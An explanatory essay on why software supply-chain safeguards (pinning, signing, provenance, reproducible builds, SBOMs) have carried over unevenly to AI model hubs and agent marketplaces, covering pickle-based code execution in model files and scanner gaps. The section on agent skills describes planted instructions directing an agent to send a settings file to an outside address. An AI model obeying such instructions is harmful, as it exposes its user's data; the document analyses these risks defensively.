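# Why security lessons from software supply-chain breaches have not carried over to AI models and agents

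## Supply-chain breaches and the safeguards that followed

A software supply chain consists of the code a program's developers write, the components they take from others, the machines that turn code into a finished product, and the services that deliver it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, or now an AI model or tool, that they obtained from someone else. They install what looks like an ordinary package or update, and the attacker's code comes with it.

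Between 2018 and 2024, a series of software supply-chain breaches and one accidental flaw in a widely used component pushed the software industry towards new safeguards. Developers learned to pin the versions they install, sign their releases, record how they built them and list the components they contain. Meanwhile, AI has developed its own supply chain, in which people download trained models from public hubs and install tools and written instructions for AI agents from online marketplaces. Many of these services opened without the safeguards, even though the software industry had already learned these lessons.

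### From source code to installation

A program starts as source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. They keep it in a repository, a shared store with a history of every change. Most of the finished program comes from dependencies, which are components written by others that the program needs to run. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a modern application can contain hundreds or thousands of them.

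A build turns the source code into the package that users install. The developer uploads the package to a registry, a public download service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A program called a package manager then looks up the package by name for the user, picks a version, and downloads and installs it with everything it depends on.

An attacker can enter a software supply chain by winning a maintainer's trust and changing the source, planting a malicious dependency, tampering with the build machine, publishing a package under a misleading name, or exploiting the package manager's rules for choosing between versions. Attackers gain the most by compromising a popular component, because the attack reaches everyone who uses that component, including people who have never heard of it.

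### Five breaches

In 2018, the maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package with about two million downloads a week, gave publishing rights to a stranger who had volunteered to look after it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the attack that followed. On 9 September the new maintainer added a small dependency, flatmap-stream, and specified a range of acceptable versions instead of one exact version. On 5 October a version within that range was released with hidden malicious code. Projects that accepted any compatible version of event-stream received the code automatically, because accepting new versions this way means trusting whoever publishes them. The code was active only in Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it stole private keys from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. Copay confirmed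 that several of its releases had carried the code, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*. The registry removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, after users had investigated an unexplained warning message.

SolarWinds sold a product called Orion that large organisations used to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, and from February 2020 it added a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access, to Orion updates as they were being built. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms on the investigation, describes malware that checked every second whether a build of Orion was running. When one was, the malware swapped one source file for a backdoored version before the compiler read it, and put the original back afterwards. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a notice to investors, SolarWinds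 traced the backdoor to its build system and reported that the source repository did not contain it. SolarWinds had put its own digital signature on the tampered product, as Krebs on Security (2021) reported, and sent it out as a routine update.

The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received that update, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The attackers then exploited fewer than 100 of those customers, including nine federal agencies. The breach helped prompt a presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021.

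In February 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan showed that attackers may not need to break into a company's systems to get their code installed there. Companies often write private packages for internal use and mix them with public ones. Birsan published packages on public registries with the same names as private ones but higher version numbers. The companies' own systems then installed his code in place of theirs, as Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains. Willison (2021) pointed out that one option in Python's package manager checks both public and private registries and takes whichever version number is highest. The technique, called dependency confusion, worked against 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned Birsan $130,000 in rewards for reporting it, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new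 type of supply-chain attack* (2021). It showed that a package's name and version number are poor evidence of what the package is. There was no central fix. *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry from the cloud software foundation CNCF, describes organisations fixing the problem one repository or one build at a time.

Unlike the other four, Log4Shell was a flaw that nobody planted. Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. In 2013 its volunteer developers accepted a contributed feature that unintentionally let anyone who could get a crafted message into a log run code on the machine. An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on 9 December, a day before the official fix was available, and five days later the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every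 second.

Responding to the Log4j flaw was so hard because nobody had a list of who used Log4j or which products contained it. This is a central finding of *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, so most of the damage it could document was the work of searching for Log4j and patching it.

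XZ Utils is a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. For more than two years, someone using the name Jia Tan worked on the project, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually became a maintainer and in February 2024 added a backdoor that let the holder of a secret key take over affected machines through SSH, the standard remote login service. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that logins were using too much processor time. He announced it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), noting that part of it existed only in the release archives. The bad versions had reached development editions of the major Linux distributions but few systems in daily use, more because of luck than any defence.

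In three of these cases, a careful reader of the source repository would have missed at least part of the attack. The malicious JavaScript was on npm but not in event-stream's public repository, the Orion backdoor existed in source form only during a build, and the script that set off the XZ backdoor was only in the release archives. Several of the safeguards below are meant to close this gap between the source people can inspect and the package they install.

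### What each safeguard can and cannot detect

Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version. The strict form identifies that version by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing any byte of the file changes the hash. Pinning by hash therefore detects substitution, and a package manager with the right hash on record would have rejected Birsan's packages. But it cannot show that the pinned version was sound, and it holds back security fixes along with malicious updates. Arvanitis and colleagues conclude that pinning would probably have delayed the event-stream attack without stopping it, since Copay's developers could still have updated by hand. Delay is a little more useful than this suggests, because the bad version of flatmap-stream was available for about seven weeks, and a team that updated every few months had a fair chance of missing it altogether.

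Signing a file lets anyone verify who released it and that it has not changed since. The publisher signs with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. This exposes impostors who lack the key and download sites that alter files. It does not help when the publisher signs a compromised file, as SolarWinds did. In the XZ case, the attacker was a legitimate maintainer. Replying to Freund's announcement, Liguori (2024) warned that this person clearly had access to the signing key, so even older releases were suspect.

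Provenance is a signed record of how, where and from what source somebody built a package. The usual standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), grades builds by how hard the record is to fake. At level 1, a record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service, instead of the developer's own computer, produces and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys away from the steps a developer controls. Users who insisted on packages built from the public repository by such a service would have rejected the hand-made XZ archives. However, an attacker who controls the build service can obtain a valid record for a tampered package.

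A reproducible build is one that anyone can repeat from the same source to get the same bytes. This could have exposed the SolarWinds tampering, because a second build on a clean machine would have produced a different file. For a closed product like Orion, however, only the company or a party with access to its source can do the second build. In the XZ case, a rebuild from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor, and only a comparison with the repository would have shown that the archive differed from it. Rebuilding also cannot detect malicious code that is in plain view in the source.

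A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Once someone has found a flaw in a component, an SBOM can help an organisation identify which of its machines contain it, though it can't detect the flaw itself. Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, was the kind of flaw SBOMs are meant to help with. Yet when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, none reported having found Log4j with them. The Board blamed inconsistent fields, missing version numbers and a lack of automation by the organisations receiving SBOMs. It still thought SBOMs were worth pursuing, and recommended improving the tools and making adoption easier.

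Review before publication means that a person or an automated scanner examines a package before users can install it. Either the project or the registry can run the review, which can catch known malware, look-alike names and careless design. The Board judged that a focused review by someone who understood the feature could have caught the Log4j flaw in 2013, but added that the volunteers could not afford one. Malicious code is harder to catch when the attacker hides it. The event-stream payload was encrypted and ran only in one company's release builds, and Arvanitis and colleagues doubt that static analysis (reading the code) or dynamic analysis (running it and watching) alone would have found it.

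| Breach | Lesson | Safeguards that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | Automatic updates extend trust to any future maintainer | Pinning; review before publication |
| SolarWinds (2020) | A genuine signature can cover a tampered build | Reproducible builds; provenance from an isolated build service |
| Dependency confusion (2021) | A name and version number do not identify a package | Pinning by hash |
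| Log4Shell (2021) | Owners cannot patch a component they do not know they have | SBOMs; expert review of new features |
| XZ Utils (2024) | A trusted maintainer can release something other than the public source | Provenance; builds from the repository instead of release archives |

The table has no separate row for signing because none of the five attackers needed to forge a signature. Provenance still depends on signing, since a provenance record is of little use if anyone can write one.

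### The same chain in AI

Each link has a counterpart in AI. The package is a set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which developers distribute as files. Training produces weights from data roughly as a build produces a package from source. The registry is a model hub, the largest being Hugging Face. The installer is a loading library, such as PyTorch, which reads the weights from disk and turns them into a working model.

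Agents brought other parts. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call online services, choosing each step based on the last. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to a tool or service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent uses to do a task. A plugin bundles skills, commands and MCP server settings so that a user can install them together. A marketplace is a catalogue from which people install any of these.

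AI systems also depend on the conventional software supply chain. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) examined 48 open-source projects typical of a working AI system and found 4,664 direct dependencies and 11,508 packages in total, or about 392 million lines of code. The old attacks work here unchanged. An early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models, did not depend on the product having to do with AI. The attackers got into its build process through a compromised dependency and published a release that stole passwords and keys.

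AI models do pose some new problems, though, because nobody can read a set of weights and say what the model will do, or rebuild the weights for comparison. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that processors finish their work in varying order, which causes small rounding differences that add up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure give different weights. A hash still proves that a file is the one its publisher released, but it doesn't show how the publisher made it.

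An agent acts with its user's permissions, as does any program the user starts, but an agent has reason to use more of that access. Arvanitis and colleagues thought that a tight sandbox around each component would probably have stopped the event-stream attack, because a package that only transforms data does not need access to the file system. Such a sandbox gives little protection against an agent that somebody has installed to read files, run commands and send messages, since its harmful actions can look just like its useful ones.

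Written instructions can also work like code. The documentation in an ordinary package does nothing until a person reads it and acts on it, but an agent acts directly on the text of a skill. A sentence telling the agent to copy a settings file to an outside address before each task could do the same harm as a malicious program, and a scanner that looks for malicious code would miss it. The agent might refuse, but that depends on the model's judgement at the time. The descriptions that tell an agent what a tool is for carry the same risk.

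### Four candidate explanations

The people who built model hubs, agent marketplaces and tool servers launched them without safeguards that the software industry had already developed, often after damaging breaches. There are four possible explanations, and all of them could be true, each for a different safeguard.

A safeguard may be missing from AI because it was never widely adopted in other software either. If few JavaScript or Python developers check signatures, a model hub's lack of signatures is part of a wider neglect across software, not a failure to carry a lesson over to AI. That wider neglect would then need explaining. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing how widely the safeguard is used in both fields.

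Safeguards from traditional software may not fit AI systems. Cesarano and Monperrus make the broad claim that traditional integrity mechanisms "do not transfer to AI systems". Their case is strong for reproducible builds of trained weights but much weaker for the newer parts of the chain. A skill is a folder of text files and an MCP server is an ordinary program, so anyone can hash, sign and pin either of them with tools that predate agent marketplaces. If poor fit were the main reason safeguards have not carried over, they should be scarce around weights and common around skills and plugins.

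Perhaps the operators who could adopt safeguards gain nothing by doing so. A marketplace that checks every submission pays for the checking and grows more slowly, while the losses from a malicious plugin fall mostly on the users who installed it. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. If this explanation is right, safeguards should appear where they cost almost nothing or where the operator itself would suffer from a breach, and should be missing elsewhere, however well everyone understands them.

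Another possible explanation is organisational forgetting, the loss over time of knowledge that an organisation or a field once had and used. A field that grows quickly takes in many people who were not there for event-stream or SolarWinds, and they may repeat old mistakes without recognising them. From outside, this looks much like the externality case, since both end with an unprotected marketplace. The two differ in what the builders knew at launch and how they respond to a reminder. Builders who had forgotten would be likely to add a cheap safeguard soon after the first incident, while those who had decided against it because of the cost would be likely to hold out until a customer or a regulator made them pay for it.

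## How far ordinary software adopted the safeguards

Interviews at nine software companies in 2022 and 2023 provide the most detailed evidence of how far such companies adopted these safeguards. The interviews took place after SolarWinds and Log4Shell but before the XZ backdoor was discovered. They cover all the safeguards, though pinning only indirectly.

### Nine security-focused companies

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption by Software Organizations* (Williams and Migues, 2025) covers 61 practitioners in the United States and Europe who worked for nine organizations. Two of the organizations had hundreds of staff and seven had thousands. All nine had mature software security groups and were already working on supply-chain risk, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it is.

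The interviews covered 73 tasks, from training staff to rebuilding products for comparison. The list merges ten earlier guides to software supply-chain security, including SLSA. Williams did the interviews, then scored each company on each task. A company got 0 if it had not started, 0.25 if it was looking into the task or had one team piloting it, 0.5 if it was making progress, 0.75 if it was close to finishing and 1 if the task was in place. The companies reviewed their scores and could contest them with evidence.

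Every company required authentication for its development environment (an average of 1.00). Automated security scanning and role-specific security training both averaged 0.97. Reproducible builds and the use of SBOMs both averaged only 0.03, delivering provenance averaged 0.08, and preventing developers from bypassing the vetting of components averaged 0.14. Williams and Migues attribute the contrast to companies having adopted the high-scoring tasks before supply-chain attacks became a concern, while having barely begun on the tasks that address malicious components and tampered builds.

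The 73 tasks do not line up exactly with the safeguards discussed here, but most have a close relative.

| Safeguard | Nearest task in the interviews | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | Verifying components before a build uses them | 0.28 |
| Signing | Protecting release integrity, which includes code signing | 0.56 |
| Signing | Requiring signed changes to source code | 0.08 |
| Provenance | Delivering provenance with a product | 0.08 |
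| Reproducible builds | Reproducible builds | 0.03 |
| SBOM | Delivering an SBOM | 0.19 |
| SBOM | Using SBOMs from others | 0.03 |
| Review | Reviewing code for security | 0.58 |
| Review | Preventing developers from bypassing component vetting | 0.14 |

Pinning is the weakest match. Williams and Migues also give a figure of 0.58 for pinned dependencies, but they get it by equating pinning with a much broader task about security features, so it is poor evidence of how many companies used pinning.

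These figures are averages of nine companies' scores, not percentages of companies. An average of 0.03 means that one company scored 0.25 and the other eight scored 0 (0.25 ÷ 9 is about 0.028), because no other combination of nine scores rounds to 0.03. So only one of the nine had made a tentative start on reproducible builds, and one (perhaps a different one) had begun to look at the SBOMs of its components. An average of 0.08 means that the nine scores add up to 0.75, which could be three companies with pilots or one that had nearly finished.

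The interviewees saw the point of reproducible builds but did not have the time and computing needed to build everything more than once. Companies also had trouble vetting components, because they compete on features and developers do not want to wait for approval before using a component. Some companies let unscanned components into their private repositories and first checked them during a production build.

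Nine companies is a small sample, and non-disclosure agreements kept a second researcher from checking the scoring. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The average adoption score for producing attestations, formal statements that a company followed secure practices, is 0.07 in the full table but 0.17 in the list of least-adopted tasks. The higher figure is probably right, since nine scores in quarter steps can average 0.17 but not 0.07, unless some companies went unscored. Adoption was low either way. The age of the interviews matters more than this discrepancy, because companies have had three years or more to catch up.

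### What has changed since

SBOMs have spread the most. The 2025 edition of the Building Security In Maturity Model, a long-running study of software security practices, found that 21% of 121 organisations produced them. Black Duck (2026), the security company that publishes the study, reported that nearly 30% more organisations did so in the next edition, which covered 111. If that is a relative increase, the share is now around 27%.

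ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, found much wider adoption when it surveyed organisations in late 2025. In its *SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), 78% of the 334 respondents had at least started with SBOMs: 44% were in a pilot or limited phase, 25% had adopted them broadly and 9% had a mature, automated process. On the scale from the nine-company interviews, that would be roughly 0.4 or 0.5, compared with 0.19 for delivering SBOMs a few years earlier. The comparison is rough, and the respondents were not typical. More than 80% were companies directly affected by the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that will require manufacturers to keep SBOMs, and 43% said the law had significantly accelerated their spending on SBOM tools.

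Use of SBOMs still lags well behind their production. Among ENISA's respondents, 39% never receive an SBOM when they buy finished software, and another 39% rarely do. Only 10% make SBOMs mandatory in supplier contracts, and 7% said they had closed the gap between generating SBOMs and using them. This is an advance on the one company in nine that had begun to look, but many organisations still produce SBOMs that few people read.

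Recent evidence on the other safeguards is scarcer. DigiCert's *State of Software Supply Chain Security* (2026), a survey by a company that sells signing services, found that only 13% of organisations fully automate code signing across all their projects, although nearly half rate their supply-chain security as mature. The other 87% may still sign their releases without fully automating the process.

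*S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a closed discussion among 18 practitioners from 17 companies, who disagreed about reproducible builds. Some thought they were achievable with enough work, though even a timestamp inserted during a build can make two outputs differ. Others did not see the value in getting the same output twice and preferred provenance. That preference is less reassuring because the earlier interviews did not find many companies delivering provenance.

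### Would the neglected safeguards have helped?

Low adoption might be sensible if the neglected tasks do little against real attacks. Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, tested the same list of tasks against SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. They read 106 reports on the three cases, matched the attackers' actions to a standard catalogue of 203 attack techniques, and found 114 of the techniques in at least one case and 12 in all three.

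The researchers then used four methods to work out which tasks counter which techniques: following links between existing security frameworks, asking a language model, adapting the catalogue's list of defences, and collecting recommendations from the reports. The results often differed, so for the existing tasks the researchers kept only the pairings that at least three methods produced. Each task's score is the number of cases it helps with multiplied by the number of techniques it counters. Multi-factor authentication, for example, helps with two cases and counters two techniques, so it scores 4.

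The ten highest-scoring tasks are below, next to how far the nine companies had adopted them.

| Task | Score against the three attacks | Average adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 90 | 0.81 |
| System monitoring | 87 | 0.81 |
| Boundary protection (controlling network traffic in and out) | 75 | 0.91 |
| Monitoring changes to configuration | 33 | 0.81 |
| Scanning development and production environments | 27 | Not in the interviews |
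| Updating dependencies | 18 | 0.44 |
| Reviewing designs for security | 18 | 0.58 |
| Controlling information flows | 15 | 0.67 |
| Protecting stored information | 12 | 0.86 |
| Fixing vulnerabilities by order of risk | 12 | 0.82 |

This evidence suggests the companies had roughly the right priorities. The four tasks with the highest scores were all well on the way to full adoption, and none of the ten is reproducible builds, provenance or SBOMs. Hamer and colleagues suggest that supply-chain security has much in common with ordinary software security, and that companies need the basics in place first. They call the tasks specific to supply chains "aspirational and forward-looking".

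However, the scoring favours tasks that do a little against many techniques. The SolarWinds attackers used 94 techniques, many of them inside customers' networks after the tampered update had arrived. Stealing passwords, copying files and moving between machines count as separate techniques, and access control earns points for much of this. A second build that exposed the tampered update before release could have prevented every later step that depended on it, but stopping an attack early earns no extra points.

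The August 2026 version of Hamer, Bowen and colleagues' *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) lists the attack techniques that each safeguard counters. Access control counters dozens, while reproducible builds, provenance, using SBOMs and requiring signed changes counter one each. The original version listed none for reproducible builds. A low score therefore means that a safeguard counters few techniques, not that it would have failed against the step it was designed to stop.

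Adopting every task on the list would still leave gaps. Hamer and colleagues found that all ten guides omit three useful measures: supporting open-source projects with money or staff, scanning environments for suspicious behaviour, and arranging in advance to work with partners during an incident. The XZ attacker got in by pressing an overstretched volunteer to share control, which is hard to prevent with tools alone.

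### What counts as a failure to carry over

These results weaken the claim that AI lost safeguards that ordinary software already had. Only one of the nine security-focused companies had even tentatively started on reproducible builds, so a model hub that launched without them was not abandoning an established practice. Much the same is true of provenance and of using SBOMs, at least until the recent growth in Europe. The people who built AI services could have read about these safeguards, but few would have used them in a previous job.

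The claim is stronger for authentication, access control, automated scanning and vulnerability disclosure, which averaged 0.81 or more. Someone who came from one of these companies to run an agent marketplace would have known these safeguards as normal practice, so leaving them out would be a failure to carry a lesson over. Code signing and security review fall in between, with averages a little over 0.5, and AI services could reasonably have adopted them or left them out.

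These companies are an incomplete baseline because they mostly make software, while model hubs and marketplaces distribute what other people make. Package registries and Linux distributions are closer comparisons, and some of them have adopted the safeguards much more fully than the companies have.

Debian, a version of Linux maintained by volunteers, is the clearest counterexample. Debian's *bits from the release team* (May 2026) announced that the project "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering the collection that becomes the next release if an independent build cannot reproduce them, and it blocks updates that make an existing package there unreproducible. Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that more than 98% of builds were already reproducible on every type of processor Debian supports, with 23,728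 packages passing.

So a safeguard that averaged 0.03 at well-funded companies is close to universal in Debian, a volunteer project. Debian has some advantages. It publishes its source code, so outsiders can repeat a build and benefit from the result, and it accepts into the next release only packages built on its own machines. One team can also set a rule for all packages. It did so when nearly all of them already complied, so the rule mainly keeps them compliant. The rule would have been much harder to impose before Debian's developers and the separate Reproducible Builds project had put in years of work.

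Debian shows that low adoption among companies doesn't make a safeguard impractical for everyone. An agent marketplace that controls its own catalogue could, like Debian, set a rule for everything in it, which a typical software company could not do for all the components it uses. New services also avoid some of the difficulties that hold older companies back. One participant in the discussion that Lin and colleagues summarise had to document a build process more than 30 years old, using tools that did not support the project's heavily customised setup. A marketplace that opened in the past few years has no such backlog, so low adoption elsewhere is a weaker excuse for not adopting the safeguards.

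## Model files that can run code

Opening a data file should not start a program. This lesson is older than any of the five breaches, and AI services have applied it better than any other lesson. Model files broke this rule for years, and many can still run code when opened. But since 2022, the largest model hub and one of the most widely used training libraries have both changed their defaults.

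### How loading a model can start a program

A trained model in memory consists of weights arranged in layers, together with settings and links to the code that uses them. PyTorch and many other Python libraries have relied on pickle, a format built into Python, to save all this to a file. Pickle can store almost any Python object, so researchers could save a model without designing a file format for it.

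It does this by storing instructions for rebuilding the object. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small interpreter inside Python carries out these instructions in order, creating lists and numbers, fetching code by name and calling functions. In an ordinary model file, one of those functions might read the weights from disk. But the format puts almost no limit on which function a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the file is loading, with the permissions of whoever loaded it.

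Attackers have uploaded models containing malicious code to Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues report that the ones researchers found collected details of the victim's machine, stole credentials or gave the attacker remote control. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) cites monitoring of the hub that found 91 malicious models in three months.

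### A warning more than twenty years old

Python's documentation has warned about pickle since at least 2003. Python 2.3, released that year, removed pickle's built-in safety checks because nobody had ever audited them, and the release notes told programmers not to load untrusted pickle data in any version of Python.

Other software had already had the same problem. Microsoft Word documents can contain small programs called macros, and viruses that spread through them appeared in 1995. For years, Microsoft relied mainly on a warning that users could click past. It didn't block macros in files from the internet by default until 2022. Java, another programming language, has its own way of turning stored data back into objects, called deserialisation. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to run code on several popular business servers. Java's developers added filters in 2017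 to limit what a program would rebuild, but mostly left application developers to set them up. Both histories suggest that warnings do little to protect people who just want to open a file.

Many AI researchers may never have seen the warning. In 2023, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* described the weakness as widely known in computer security but not in the broader machine learning community. If so, most people sharing models had never learned the lesson, and organisational forgetting is the wrong description.

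### Four changes to model loading

Nicolas Patry, a developer at Hugging Face, created a replacement format called safetensors, which the company released in September 2022. A safetensors file contains only blocks of numbers and, before them, a header of at most 100 MB that lists each block's name, shape and position. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the code that turns the numbers into a working model has to come from somewhere else, usually a library the user has already installed.

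Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI then commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*). EleutherAI reported that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They did find that missing checks allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, and the developers fixed this.

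Hugging Face introduced safetensors in stages. Its transformers library, which many programs use to load models, already loaded a safetensors file in preference to a pickle file if the user had installed safetensors. After the audit, the company made safetensors part of the standard installation. It planned to wait a few months before making safetensors the default format for saving, so that most people could read the new files before they encountered one. It made that change in 2023.

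Scanning was the second remedy. Hugging Face checks every upload with ClamAV, a general malware scanner, and with Picklescan, which it developed with Microsoft. Picklescan lists the functions a pickle file would call and warns about suspicious ones. Two security companies later added their own scanners, Protect AI in late 2024 and JFrog in early 2025. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

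PyTorch took a third approach by adding an optional restricted loader in late 2022, which still reads pickle files but runs only instructions on a short approved list. Version 2.6 made this loader the default. Kellas and colleagues date the change to November 2024, but the finished version came out in January 2025. Users can still add to the list or turn the restriction off.

The fourth change concerns code stored alongside the weights. The transformers library already contains the code for common model designs, but researchers who invent a new design often put their own Python files in the model's repository. The library runs those files only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. Storing the weights in a safe format such as safetensors doesn't protect against these files, which can do whatever their author wants when they run.

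PyTorch still saves models in the pickle format by default. In April 2026 safetensors moved to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that hosts PyTorch and related projects. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) mentions work with the PyTorch team on using safetensors inside PyTorch's core, which could eventually end PyTorch's reliance on pickle.

### How much pickle is left

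How common each file format appears depends heavily on what one counts. Kellas and colleagues studied the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *ZipLLM* (2025) measured storage space instead. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) gives a total for safetensors. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) counted models in GGUF (which people mostly use to run compressed models on their own computers) and ONNX (which moves models between frameworks). The percentages for safetensors, GGUF and ONNX are rough, because each divides a total by the number of models on the hub at a slightly different date.

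| Format | Date | Amount on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, alone or with other formats | March 2025 | 44.9% of popular repositories |
| Pickle only | March 2025 | 21% of popular repositories |
| Safetensors | 2025 | Over 700,000 models, roughly 40% of the hub |
| Safetensors and GGUF together | 2025 | Over 90% of storage |
| GGUF | May 2026 | 177,691 models, about 7% of the hub |
| ONNX | May 2026 | 41,632 models, under 2% of the hub |

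The storage figure overstates how widely the safer formats are used, since a few very large recent models take up as much room as thousands of small old ones. The 44.9% figure probably overstates the danger, because about half of those repositories also offer another format, often safetensors, and the transformers library picks the safetensors file when there is one. The pickle-only share is the best guide to the remaining exposure. It may be higher than 21%, because Kellas and colleagues also mention 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27% of their sample. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle files.

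*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found safetensors in only 6.6% of models released with weights, far below the other estimates. This looks like an undercount. The figures could be compatible if safetensors were common among popular models and rare elsewhere, but *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found only a slight difference in safetensors use between the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models and the bottom 80%. That comparison can't settle the matter because the sample left out models with fewer than two likes.

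### Flagged models in public code

A risky file does harm only if someone loads it, so Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, looked at where such files are used. They searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. They also found flagged models in 1,239 Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

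A flag means that a scanner matched something in a model file to its list of threats, not that the file is malicious. The match may be to a harmless feature that an attacker could also use. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a harmless model containing a custom layer that did nothing, Hugging Face labelled it unsafe. The flagged model mentioned most often in public code is one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. Three months of monitoring found 91 malicious models, while 51,700 models had reported issues. This gap also suggests that many flagged models are not malicious, although the two counts come from different methods and periods.

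Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers load these models. They converted 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, into graphs of how data and decisions flow through each program. An algorithm found 809 structures that recur in the graphs around the name of a flagged model, which the researchers reduced to 195 by dropping those contained in larger ones. In the simplest, the developer passes the model's name directly to a loading function. In others, the name first goes through a variable or a helper function, or the program loads the model only under some condition.

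None of the structures included a check of the model's hash or provenance. Where loading depended on a condition, the condition was practical, such as whether the computer already had a copy. The algorithm keeps only the most frequent structures, so it could have missed a few projects that do check, but such checks must be rare.

The evidence on whether developers load the files unsafely is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues identified 533 places where a program loads, without adequate protection, a model flagged for unsafe deserialisation. In 261 of these, the developer had either turned off an available safeguard or left out the setting that controls it. Developers who leave out the setting in PyTorch 2.6 or later get the restricted loader anyway, so some of the 261 are probably safe. How many depends on which version of PyTorch each project runs.

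### What the safeguards leave to users

The restricted loader protects people only if it can open their models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would reject. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers have responded by turning the restriction off for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. Someone who loads a Flair model then has to rely on scanners and their own judgement.

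This problem may be solvable. PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, reads a library's source code to work out which functions its genuine models need and allows only those. In a test set, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. Users whose harmless models fail to load have a reason to switch the protection off.

Digregorio and colleagues tested products whose makers say they can safely load a complete model, not just its weights. They examined Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, and Skops, a tool for sharing simpler models, and found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code. Both products store a model's structure as JSON, a plain text format for data. One flaw let the text name an ordinary system function where Keras expected a layer of the network, and Keras would import the function and run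 it. Avoiding pickle therefore isn't enough, because a text file that specifies which functions a program should call carries much the same risk. Safetensors avoids this risk by leaving out such instructions.

Another flaw was very simple. When someone opened a file in Keras's older format, the library ignored its "safe mode" setting without telling them. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to fix this and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

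Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably detect malicious model files. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws had become public. The scanners labeled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of them supported that format, which Hugging Face itself had created.

Labels like these affect what people are willing to load. In a survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when safe mode was on. The number worried about the file running code fell from 44 to 8. Nearly three-quarters said a hub with built-in scanning would make them more comfortable. The sample is small, but it suggests that an unreliable safeguard could be worse for users than none if it persuades them to open files they would otherwise avoid.

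Users bear the most responsibility for safety when a model comes with its own code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found code for loading the model in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share was higher on two smaller hubs, OpenCSG (3.20%) and ModelScope (4.65%). These percentages understate the importance of such code, since some very prominent models, such as DeepSeek-R1, need it.

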